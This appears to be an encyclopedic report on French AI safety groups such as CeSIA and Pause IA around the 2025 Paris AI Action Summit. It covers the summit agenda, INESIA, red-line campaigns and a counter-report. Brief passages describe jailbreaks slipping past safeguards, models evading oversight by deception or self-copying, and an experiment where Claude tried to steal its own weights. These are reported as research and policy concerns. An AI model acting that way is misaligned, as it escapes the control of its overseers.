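# The French AI safety community and the Paris AI Action Summit, late 2024 to February 2025

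## The summit's move from safety to action, and the French safety groups

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence, after Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's summit in Seoul in May 2024. France named its summit for "action" rather than "safety" and made the dangers of advanced AI one subject among several, which worried the few French non-profits that work on those dangers. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) responded by working within the official process. Pause IA, the French branch of a volunteer movement that wants development of the most dangerous models halted until they can be made safe, campaigned against the agenda.

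AI safety is the study and prevention of serious harm from AI systems. Much of it deals with misuse, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and with loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The most extreme form of either is catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. These concerns are mainly about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. Developers train these models on data rather than writing rules for their behaviour, so they have to test them to find out what they can do. Much safety work therefore consists of evaluations, in which testers try, before a model's release, to get it to do something dangerous.

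According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, politicians adopted the term "AI safety" because it could cover cybersecurity and disinformation while also reassuring people who feared extinction. The usual French term, *sécurité de l'IA*, is also ambiguous, since it can mean either AI safety or AI security.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and France, joined the European Union in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. Britain capped attendance at 100 people, according to Laura Caroli in CSIS's *France's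 AI Action Summit*. The British government also launched the first AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates advanced models and studies their risks, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science.

The summits began to move away from safety as their sole subject before Paris. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, notes that South Korea had dropped "safety" from the summit's title and added innovation and inclusion as pillars. The leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), had only eleven signatories, including France and the EU.

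Seoul nevertheless produced the most specific safety promises of the series, and several were due by the Paris summit. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, lists them. Sixteen companies signed commitments under which leading developers would publish, before the French summit, how they measure the risks of their most advanced models. Ministers from 27 countries, plus the EU, agreed to work out shared thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without added safeguards. Their examples were a model that gives real help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one able "to evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying itself. Governments were to have proposals ready for discussion ahead of Paris. France signed the ministers' agreement, while China attended the summit but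 did not sign.

### Where safety sat in the Paris programme

The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the summit's five tracks, each led by an envoy. The public interest AI track was to create a platform for shared datasets and open models, so that countries and charities would not depend on a few companies. The future of work track dealt with training, negotiation between employers and unions, and a network of observatories to monitor AI's effects on jobs. The innovation and culture track covered the spread of AI through business, as well as copyright, journalism and minority languages. The global governance track, whose working group India co-chaired, was meant to coordinate the many overlapping international initiatives.

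Safety fell under the remaining track, trust in AI. Its envoy was Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. The track's promised results covered AI's effect on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, and the manipulation of information. The track also covered ethics and discrimination. The organisers called safety and security "central to trust" and said the summit would take stock of the voluntary commitments that companies had already made.

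Unlike the Seoul promises, that text mentions neither thresholds nor systems that escape human control. It treats serious risk as a matter of what malicious people might do with AI. The second omission was deliberate. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, told an interviewer that there was no evidence of that risk today. Her position is consistent with what France signed in Seoul, where ministers spoke of a capability that models might come to have. But thresholds were meant to be agreed before there was evidence, so its absence today is a weak reason for leaving them off the programme. The company commitments fared somewhat better. Many signatories published their frameworks, according to CSIS, though none presented one at the summit, where they preferred to show new products.

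### The organisers' case

Bouverot explained why the summit's name changed from "safety" to "action". Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, quotes her as telling the Washington AI Network podcast that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". As for "action", she said that after two summits "you do want to tell people that you're not just meeting ...". But she also said in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks", and in the same sentence asked for equal effort on the good outcomes.

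Her best argument was for including more countries. By the organisers' count, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. The Paris summit was meant to be broader. More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and charities worked in the five groups from the summer of 2024, and over a thousand participants came to the summit itself. The French Foreign Ministry later counted 28 heads of state and government. If AI crosses borders as easily as everyone at Bletchley agreed, rules that a few rich countries write for themselves will not work for long, and the government of a country like Kenya or Indonesia has more reason to come for affordable tools and training than for a discussion of extinction. However, CSIS judged that the summit's size made consensus much harder to reach.

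The organisers also thought the earlier summits had focused on too narrow a set of dangers. In the press kit they called AI's energy use "untenable", citing forecasts of a tenfold rise between 2023 and 2026, and warned that power was concentrating in a few private companies. Pouget describes a fear in French official thinking that safety rules could make this concentration worse, because the American giants could afford to comply with heavy duties on anyone who trains a powerful model, while newcomers could not. A government-appointed advisory commission on AI, which Bouverot had co-chaired, held this view. According to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association, the commission's report, which set an optimistic tone, and Bouverot's appointment to run the summit both date from March 2024.

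There is a good argument against the wider agenda even if jobs and energy matter as much as extreme risks. As RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes, the United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI were already dealing with the broad social questions, and Bletchley was meant to complement them by concentrating on extreme risks. Widening the agenda in Paris therefore replaced the one venue for extreme risks with another for the broad questions.

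On 5 February, five days before the summit opened, Bouverot appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the lower house of parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) shows how she ranked her aims. She wanted people to understand AI through concrete uses in health, industry, climate and education, and said that experimenting with it would show them it is a practical tool and not science fiction. She called the economic objective of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI "clear". She spoke of a third way, distinct from the American and the Chinese, built on open-source models that are smaller, use less energy and serve particular purposes. Two initiatives would come out of the summit, a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI.

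AI safety, in the sense used at the Bletchley summit, hardly came up in the two-hour session. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, described two camps, techno-optimists and "alarmists" who stress possibly existential risks, but nobody pursued the point. The deputies asked about data centres, dockers, teachers and DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had just unsettled the markets. Bouverot can't be blamed for what the deputies didn't ask, but their choice of questions suggests that the organisers' priorities were close to those of the French political class.

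Macron's language depended on the audience. In his editorial for the press kit, he put "trusted" AI systems, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", first among the summit's priorities. In his speech on the evening of 10 February, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he announced €109 billion of investment in France, promised to simplify regulation and told his listeners "Let's rush". The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur in the speech. However, he was talking to investors and said that leaders would turn to regulation and the public interest the next day, so it would be unfair to treat the speech as his whole policy.

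The argument for competitiveness is reasonable, since a country with no serious AI industry has little say over how others build the technology. It is also the part of France's case most open to suspicion, because France had a company to protect. Neuillé writes that during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules, arguing that they could be lethal for firms such as the French developer Mistral. Pouget, who was sympathetic to the French approach, warned seven months before the summit that France would have to convince others it was not simply protecting its own national champions.

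### INESIA

The organisers could cite one new institution, the national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA), which Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced on 31 January 2025. According to InDiplomacy, she said it would help people understand the models "to build trust".

INESIA is in effect a joint programme of four existing bodies. They are LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science research institute; and PEReN, a state team of experts on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, leads INESIA with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Its three missions are to evaluate how reliable and capable models are, to secure advanced models, and to support regulation. INESIA could draw on its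 members' expertise, as LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in areas from language processing to robotics. According to its own announcement, ANSSI brought to the summit week a guide to the cyber risks of AI systems with 19 international co-signatories.

INESIA's powers and budget are less clear. The government created no new legal structure for it, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). LNE mentions support from France 2030, the state's investment plan, but neither account gives an amount or describes any right to demand access to a company's model or to delay a release. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* had earlier asked for considerably more. It proposed a French AI authority whose main task would be to rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of the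 most advanced systems, with an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step, and complained that France was already late. INESIA looks like that first step, though it arrived a month after the deadline and without the proposed authority. The French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) called it "une première en Europe", although Britain's institute was more than a year older.

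The French state organised safety as a technical service that would make people and companies confident enough to adopt AI, and placed it under national security officials. INESIA also gave France a seat in the international network of AI safety institutes. This would reassure someone whose main fear is an attack on a hospital's computers, but it offers less to someone who thinks the most advanced models may become uncontrollable, because testing helps with that only if somebody is able to act on a bad result.

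### The French safety groups

Few people in France held that second view, and most had come to it recently. Their community grew out of EffiSciences, an association that encourages students and young researchers to work on pressing global problems. EffiSciences had taught AI safety for two years when it set up CeSIA in the spring of 2024 (May, according to CeSIA's funding page on Manifund, a website where small projects ask for donations). By then it had reached more than 1,000 students and, by its own estimate, steered over 30 people towards careers in the field. Its ML4Good residential courses had spread to several other countries.

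CeSIA was at first barely distinct from its parent, EffiSciences. CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, had coordinated most of the AI work at EffiSciences. Florent Berthet, its head of operations, was still running EffiSciences. He had earlier co-founded the French branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good and has long backed work on AI risk. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was the part-time scientific director. Donations went through EffiSciences because CeSIA was not yet a legal entity.

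The founders asked for about $338,000 to run CeSIA for a year, mostly to pay the equivalent of six full-time salaries, and had raised $150,000. More than 15 volunteers helped. By comparison, the foundation for public interest AI that Bouverot was preparing had €2.5 billion over five years, according to a figure the committee's chairman quoted at her hearing. Neel Nanda, a well-known safety researcher, asked on the funding page whether such a small, new organisation could do advocacy, technical research and training at once. Berthet conceded that it might have to narrow its work. Less than a year before the summit, he said CeSIA had begun talking to public institutions about technical projects, chiefly a set of tests for the safeguards around language models, but had "yet to engage on advocacy per se" and was still recruiting for its policy post.

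Three other groups made up most of the rest of the community. SaferAI, a non-profit founded by Siméon Campos, works on risk management. It rates AI companies on how well they handle the dangers of their own models and contributes to the technical standards that accompany the AI Act. Pause IA relied on volunteers and aimed its campaigning more at the general public and elected politicians than at ministries. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who makes popular science videos, co-founded Tournesol to build a recommendation system in which volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which deserve a wider audience. Tournesol grew out of concern about the harm that recommendation algorithms already do, so its members could more easily agree with critics of AI who consider talk of extinction a distraction.

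That last division concerned CeSIA's founders from the beginning. On the funding page, they listed polarising the French debate between people who work on AI ethics and people who work on AI safety as one way they might fail, and they already saw "sparks" between the two groups. They hoped to prevent this by inviting both to the same round tables. Another possible failure they listed was that CeSIA would have too little influence, and that France would take positions that undermined international coordination on AI risk.

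## CeSIA's case for working within the official process

CeSIA published its strategy in December 2024, two months before the summit, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. By then it had eight employees and three freelancers. CeSIA called AI safety a coordination problem "at its root", because developers and governments have to adopt any methods researchers find for making models safer, and will do so only if enough people understand why it matters. It thought many developers and policymakers, and most of the public, were "completely oblivious" to potentially catastrophic risks. It therefore spent much of its time informing people, and looked for work that nobody else was likely to do.

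CeSIA thought France was worth the effort because Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI all had offices or laboratories there, which gave French policy unusual weight. The government also promoted open models, which anyone can download and modify. CeSIA feared that this would give more people the means to misuse AI and leave fewer ways to control a dangerous model after its release.

The strategy assumes that officials are uninformed rather than unconvinced, and some clearly were uninformed. CeSIA's director, Segerie, wrote that audiences at his introductory talks at various institutions were not familiar with scaffolding, the software that lets a chatbot use tools and carry out tasks by itself. People who don't know that a chatbot can become an agent will find talk of losing control strange. Bouverot, however, had already dismissed loss of control for lack of evidence, and another briefing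 was unlikely to change her mind.

CeSIA preferred to persuade officials with demonstrations. It generally showed them failures that had already happened and left out theory such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Some of its examples came from BELLS, its main technical project, which tests safeguards rather than the model itself. Safeguards are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs for problems. Every safeguard tested detected fewer than 34.2% of the jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) in at least one set. This is a worst-case measure, and the same safeguard may do well on other jailbreaks, but it is useful to an official who has heard from a company that its model is safe because a filter monitors it.

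But jailbreaks are evidence about misuse, which the organisers already had on their programme. Evidence about loss of control was scarcer, and it had less effect than CeSIA's theory implies. Segerie pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, in an artificial setting, sometimes tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) when it had an easy opportunity. He commented that "nobody seems to care".

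### The consultation, the symposium and the round tables

In September 2024, the French government and its civil society partners invited technical and policy experts to comment on the summit's agenda (Depp, Egan and colleagues, 2024, *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris*). The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran this consultation alongside a larger one for citizens. Over 200 experts and more than 10,000 citizens took part, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. One of the five resulting priorities, "shared standards for safe AI", addressed safety and included clear thresholds for oversight and a report card on whether companies keep their commitments. The organisers had left the thresholds promised in Seoul out of their programme, but the advice they received included them.

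CeSIA sent in a submission and says that the final report to the organisers cited it 11 times. Segerie repeats the number in his CV, but that isn't independent confirmation. Other contributors also praised their own part. OpenMined, which works on ways to evaluate AI while protecting privacy, calls its own expertise "invaluable" in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*. Eleven citations would be a good result among 200 experts. They would show that The Future Society found the submission useful, but not that the organisers acted on it.

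The Paris AI safety symposium took place at Sorbonne University on 14 October 2024. The speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Dan Nechita, who had led technical negotiations on the AI Act. CeSIA wrote in one place that it "organized" the symposium and in another that it "co-organized" it. Sorbonne's event page names Vincent Corruble as the organiser and CeSIA as one of three supporters, but Corruble was also CeSIA's scientific director, so these accounts differ less than they seem to. *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l’Action sur l’IA* (Bello, 2025) also lists the symposium among the events of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

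CeSIA ran the morning tutorial alone, and it sold out. The tutorial was aimed mainly at young researchers and opened with half an hour on when AI might reach human level, the kind of speculative subject CeSIA was cautious about raising with officials. In the afternoon, people developing the French safety institute joined a panel with PRISM Eval and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. CeSIA reported "unanimous interest" among the panel in red lines, meaning limits on AI behaviour or use that governments would agree must never be crossed. The panellists made no commitment by expressing interest, but agreement from a panel that included Hugging Face carries more weight than agreement among safety researchers.

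Red lines became CeSIA's main policy idea. CeSIA argued for them publicly in a French op-ed titled, in English, "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". It describes the piece once as written "with" Bengio and once as "supported by" him, which implies a smaller role. The idea suits a group that works with governments, because governments can agree to forbid a few things without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, and a state that thinks loss of control is far-fetched gives up little by promising never to allow it.

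CeSIA's round tables, the Turing Dialogues, included the OECD, Mistral, Mozilla, the Canadian research institute Mila and several French public bodies, including the data protection authority (CNIL), ANSSI and LNE. CeSIA also gave presentations on AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations. A further series on governance, in January and February 2025, was an official side event of the summit, a label the organisers gave to events run by outside bodies.

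LNE mattered most to CeSIA, which expected the laboratory to set up France's national AI evaluation body. CeSIA says it advised the government on the project, but it is the only source for that claim. LNE and ANSSI both joined the new body, INESIA, but do not lead it, so CeSIA's best contacts were at the organizations that would do the testing rather than those in charge.

CeSIA held another official side event on 11 February, the day the leaders met. It was about how AI safety institutes could help scientists and governments agree on the main risks of general-purpose AI, and CeSIA promised in its invitation to discuss the first results from the international network of institutes. This was a shrewd choice, as France had announced its own institute, INESIA, eleven days earlier. Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* confirms the official label and CeSIA's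 leading role. The university expected Britain's institute to take part, and listed INESIA and the EU's AI Office as "subject to change". In his CV, Segerie (2026) names different partners: GovAI, a research centre on AI governance; METR, which tests what advanced models can do; and the United Nations. Neither list establishes who spoke on the day.

### Nine YouTubers and three million views

CeSIA also hoped to reach officials through the public, reasoning that policymakers listen to their families and colleagues. It worked with nine French YouTubers, and one video got more than three million views in a month. CeSIA concluded that the video had reached "almost 10%" of French YouTube users, perhaps a larger share than any AI safety video in any other language.

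The calculation assumes, as CeSIA does, that half of French people watch YouTube. Half of France's roughly 68 million inhabitants is 34 million, and three million is 8.8% of that. Segerie later gave the month's total as 3.5 million, or 10.3%. His CV lists four million, without a time period.

But someone who watches the video twice can add two views, and the total also includes viewers outside France, in Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec or French-speaking Africa. If a third of the three million views were repeats or came from abroad, two million people in France saw the video, or 5.9% of the assumed audience. If two thirds of the French watch YouTube rather than half, the share falls to 4.4%. These corrections are guesses, but nearly all the likely errors in CeSIA's figure make it too high.

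Even two million people is a very large audience for an organisation with eight employees, and Segerie is probably right that the work was cheap for what it achieved. It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to CeSIA, because its description of the work, "collaborated/advised/gave interviews", could mean anything from help with a script to one conversation. Nobody has shown that the viewers changed their minds, or that any official heard about it from them.

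### SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

SaferAI took a narrower approach. It co-organised a half-day of official side events at the OECD's headquarters, also on 11 February, with the OECD, a United Nations human rights project and the AI Standards Hub. OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* lists the speakers, which is much firmer evidence than CeSIA has for its own event. SaferAI's panel discussed what a developer's safety framework must contain before an outsider can audit it. The speakers included Kilian Gross of the European Commission, Agnès Delaborde of LNE and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. These were people who would write, test or have to follow such rules, and the question was specific enough for them to make progress without any leader's attention.

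The Future of Life Institute had a representative for the summit, Imane Bello, and held monthly breakfasts on AI safety in Paris. In its recommendations, written in French, the institute first thanked Macron and Bouverot for emphasising action, then asked for much of what the organisers had left out. Bello wanted independent experts to discuss loss of control at the summit. Bello also wanted a live demonstration of dangerous capabilities and a joint test of one advanced model by two countries' safety institutes. The institute called on companies to agree to independent evaluation, which Bello presented as a conclusion of the expert consultation. It also called on governments to draw red lines around five dangers: AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

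In response to the complaint that a broad summit had replaced the one venue for extreme risks, Bello also suggested that future summits have two parts, one for the countries and companies with the most advanced AI and another for wider opportunities in the public interest. This would keep both Bouverot's larger guest list and the Bletchley agenda.

The institute published these final recommendations on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. By then it was too late to follow one of them, that companies should present their safety frameworks well in advance of the summit. The institute had given some warning by sending interim recommendations in November, but the organisers' working groups had started months earlier.

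### Whether access changed anything

Five days before the summit, Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, complained that civil society is typically heard "only once the decisions have been taken", as a formality, though it thought the public consultation had been valuable. This wider complaint is also an objection to CeSIA's approach, and the timing supports it. The working groups had started before the experts received their invitation in September, and safety was already part of the "trust" track by the time CeSIA could comment.

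The side events had a similar weakness. An official label put CeSIA on the programme without bringing its subject before the heads of government. CSIS observed that while companies and investors looked for business, everyone else seemed to be holding "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit", where some events dealt with loss of control. The label may even have helped the organisers, who could point to such events as proof that they had not neglected safety.

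CeSIA can reply that a summit is a poor test of work meant to build knowledge and contacts over years, and that access did not stop it from supporting a counter-report to the summit. It has a better example in Brussels, where it contributed to all three rounds of drafting for the code of practice that spells out what the AI Act requires of general-purpose models. According to Segerie's CV, the final draft included some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word, and he has since become an official evaluator of manipulation risks for the EU's AI Office, as part of a consortium. This too is his own account. But unlike a citation in a consultation report, a sentence in a code that rests on binding law can change what a company does. If the Brussels claim is right, access was most useful where officials needed technical help to finish a legal text, which the Paris summit did not have.

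### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

After the summit, CeSIA took the idea of red lines further than any of its other ideas. On 22 September 2025, it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, which had run the expert consultation for the Paris work, and the Berkeley research centre of Russell, who had spoken at the symposium. The call's launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports support from more than 70 organisations and 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates. Marcus's *AI red lines* confirms that Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call at the United Nations that day. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, signed the call although he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in its warning that AI could soon far surpass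 human abilities.

The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives examples of both kinds of limit. Limits on use could prohibit handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and limits on behaviour could prohibit systems that copy themselves without human authorisation or that people cannot shut down after losing control of them. But the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The call also does not mention extinction. In the forum discussion under *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a defender of the text argued that the word would have "more costs than benefits". CeSIA had taken the same approach with French officials, and it attracted a broad coalition. PauseAI and Tournesol both signed,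 as did Z.ai, a Chinese developer of advanced models. The drawback is that the signatories have not had to settle anything on which they might disagree, such as how to measure whether a model has crossed a line.

By mid-2026 the campaign had more than 300 prominent supporters and 90 organisations. It had held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up "independently" at every workshop, but that word is too strong because they convened the workshops themselves. Some of their other claims also need care. Their account of events since the launch lists Pope Francis among the political leaders who supported binding limits, but he died five months before the launch. Segerie's CV lists ten "former heads of state" among the signatories, while the website gives a combined total of eleven former heads of state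 and ministers.

Governments have moved more slowly. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the next summit, in India in February 2026. In Delhi, CeSIA instead helped run another workshop alongside the summit, with officials from the EU, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere. It titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The organisers were more encouraged by France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and, by their account, named AI safety as a priority that February. By the end of the year, they aim to secure either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers opening them. This is more modest than the call itself, because even if they succeed, the enforceable agreement will still have to be negotiated.

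## Pause IA's case for public opposition

CeSIA expected officials to take extreme risks more seriously once they understood them. Pause IA thought the French officials in charge of AI already knew about the warnings and had chosen to ignore them. If so, more briefings would achieve little, and the safety groups needed voters to put pressure on officials. Maxime Fournes, then president of Pause IA and now chief executive of the international movement PauseAI, had been an AI engineer and researcher.

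The movement describes the pause it wants in two ways. PauseAI's *Next International Protest*, its call for demonstrations around the summit, proposes to stop training systems "more powerful than the most advanced AI" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under control. Chatbots already in use could stay. PauseAI's petition, *Make AI Safety the Focus at the Paris AI Action Summit!*, calls for a broader pause on developing "general capability AI systems" until people can also govern them "in a way that benefits everyone". A technical breakthrough could satisfy the first condition, but the second depends on politics and might never be satisfied, so the broader pause might not be temporary.

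Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* responds to the common objection that a pause is unrealistic. It argues that societies routinely decide which technologies people may develop, and cites surveys in which nearly 70% of the public support a pause and more than 60% favour a treaty banning artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. French opinion looks more divided in an OpinionWay poll described in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. Only 8% of respondents wanted faster development, but support for a pause was at most 42%, because that figure also includes people who wanted to slow development strongly rather than pause it temporarily.

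Public support would not be enough to make a pause work. A country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, which is why the movement wants a treaty. Enforcing one would require a way to detect violations. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so violations would become harder to detect the longer the pause lasted.

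A treaty would also need the United States and China, and both were coming to Paris, which explains why a volunteer movement cared so much about a conference agenda. PauseAI later argued, in an appeal for funds, that a social movement makes efforts to govern AI more likely to succeed, and that the AI safety community had badly neglected this work. CeSIA's contacts and Pause IA's demonstrations could in principle help each other, since officials who are already inclined to act can do so more easily when voters are asking them to.

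### The counter-report

Pause IA's most substantial work was a 96-page counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). The title plays on *AI: Our Ambition for France*, the report that the government's advisory commission on AI had published on 13 March 2024. Bouverot had co-chaired the commission with the economist Philippe Aghion, so Pause IA was also attacking the thinking behind the summit. Volunteers spent about 400 hours on the counter-report. An English draft of their summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, urges France to use the summit to lead on AI safety, which shows that they were writing before it took place.

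The draft contains seven criticisms:

1. The commission ignored the warnings of most AI experts without giving a reason.
2. It did not anticipate how AI would develop in the short term.
3. It left out the scientific field of AI safety completely.
4. It distorted data and facts to support an overly optimistic view.
5. It played down the risks it did identify, especially for jobs and cybersecurity.
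6. It failed to apply the precautionary principle to potentially catastrophic risks.
7. Its work was less rigorous than similar reports from other countries.

The first criticism is overstated. Elsewhere in the same draft, the experts whom the commission ignored are described as "a significant portion of AI experts", and the majority is only among AI *safety* experts. People usually go into AI safety because the dangers worry them, so a majority among them is weak evidence about the whole field. The weaker claim is still serious, because a commission that rejects the view of a large minority of specialists should explain why.

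Pause IA's third criticism was that the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle discussed very advanced AI without drawing on the research. One chapter of the commission's report asks "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" Pouget similarly wrote in a Carnegie Endowment article (2024) that the commission "largely dismisses the risks as hype", although he also thought that reasonable people could disagree about how severe or imminent those risks are. The chapters are also short. According to the table of contents, those on whether AI threatens artistic creation and the quality of information are about two pages each.

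The second criticism has held up best. Pause IA complained that the commission judged each risk by what AI had been able to do in the past, as if progress were about to stop, and that this made all its other underestimates worse. Models have become far more capable since. The draft contrasts the commission's two sentences on cybersecurity with a finding that AI already beat 88% of human hackers in some competitions. Such competitions use prepared puzzles, which are easier than attacking a company's real network, but the result was still a reason to expect trouble, and the commission should have covered it in more detail.

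Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. The principle has constitutional force in France only for environmental damage, so Pause IA's point was political rather than legal. It is still a reply to Bouverot's remark that there was no evidence of loss of control, because under the principle a lack of proof doesn't settle whether to act. Someone must still show that the danger is plausible and that the precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

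Pause IA made its harshest accusation over jobs, where the draft says the commission "openly manipulates data". The draft gives two grounds. The commission called one approach to measuring AI's effect inconclusive, then two sentences later said it showed a "positive effect on employment". The commission also cited a study that put the risk of AI replacing work at 30%, then reached a positive conclusion without explaining why the study didn't change that conclusion.

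Neither is manipulation, which would mean altering or misreporting figures. The first may not be a contradiction. A study can find that companies adopting AI hire more people yet be inconclusive about the whole economy, because those companies may be taking business from competitors that then cut staff. A 30% risk of replacement also doesn't mean 30% fewer jobs, since new work may appear as old work goes. But if the commission was relying on these arguments, it needed to make them. According to Pause IA, it went straight to the optimistic conclusion, which the group could fairly have called selective.

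The other error concerns two texts from 2023 that people often confuse. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Pause IA, the commission mocked the warnings about extinction and attributed the statement to the wrong institution.

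The mistake matters because different people signed the two texts. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter. A reader who confuses the two will think that talk of extinction came from people who wanted to halt the industry, when some of it came from the people running it. Still, the three executives' signatures support Pause IA's fears but not its call for a pause, since they accepted that the risk was real and kept building AI.

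### Conflicts of interest and the four demands

Pause IA blamed most of these faults on the commission's membership. It said that industry figures who favoured fast, lightly regulated development dominated the commission, and that no AI safety expert sat on it. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a guide written for the AI safety community, describes several of the members. Arthur Mensch had founded Mistral. Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, had invested in Mistral and worked to loosen the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral was Google's scientific director. Martin Tisné went on to lead the summit's public interest track, which gave the commission another link to the summit, besides Bouverot.

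The conflict is clearest for Mensch and O, who stood to lose money if France backed strict rules for companies like Mistral. Meta gave LeCun an interest too, but his doubts about catastrophic risk are a scientific opinion that he has defended in public for years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both think the risk is serious. A government may reasonably want LeCun on its commission, but it's harder to justify having both him and Mensch, another well-known sceptic, with nobody to argue the other side. These conflicts of interest don't show that the commission was wrong, but they give readers a reason to expect its arguments in full. Pause IA found that it gave hardly any on extreme risks.

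Pause IA had 14 experts review the counter-report, and it distinguished "validation" from "support". Experts who validated the text vouched for its analysis. Support meant backing the initiative more generally, without necessarily agreeing with the movement's main aim, and one supporter said he did not necessarily favour a pause. The experts' involvement is therefore good evidence that the criticisms were competent, but not that all 14 agreed with Pause IA's policy.

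The counter-report's own demands were moderate. Pause IA asked the government to:

- change the commission's membership, to remove conflicts of interest and add other kinds of expertise;
- consult AI safety experts urgently;
- have an addendum written on the risks that the commission had ignored;
- open an informed public debate on the future of AI in France.

None of the four demands is for a pause. Someone who thought the danger was small could agree to all of them, simply on the grounds that a national strategy should cover it. CeSIA supported the counter-report while working with the summit's organisers, and there was little contradiction in doing both, given these demands.

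There is no known reply from the commission. In the autumn of 2024 the state consulted experts and citizens about the summit, but not about the commission's report. The experts' advice included the safety thresholds that Pause IA would have wanted. The citizens' consultation was further from the debate Pause IA had in mind. The title of its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), is the question put to participants. The organisers also wanted ideas for preventing "inappropriate or abusive uses", so people could raise dangers. But the question presupposes that development will continue, and Pause IA wanted the public to discuss whether it should.

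### The forum, the protests and the petition

Pause IA planned a day of talks and round tables in Paris for the weekend before the summit. Its *Presentation Document* gives the working title as "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI" and the date as 8 or 9 February, with the auditorium still to be confirmed. The group hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations. It invited officials, researchers and journalists as well as the public, and planned to present its own draft of an international treaty and hold a competition for young researchers. The tone was much gentler than the counter-report's. Pause IA wrote that many people feel powerless about AI and that it wanted to show there was still time to act.

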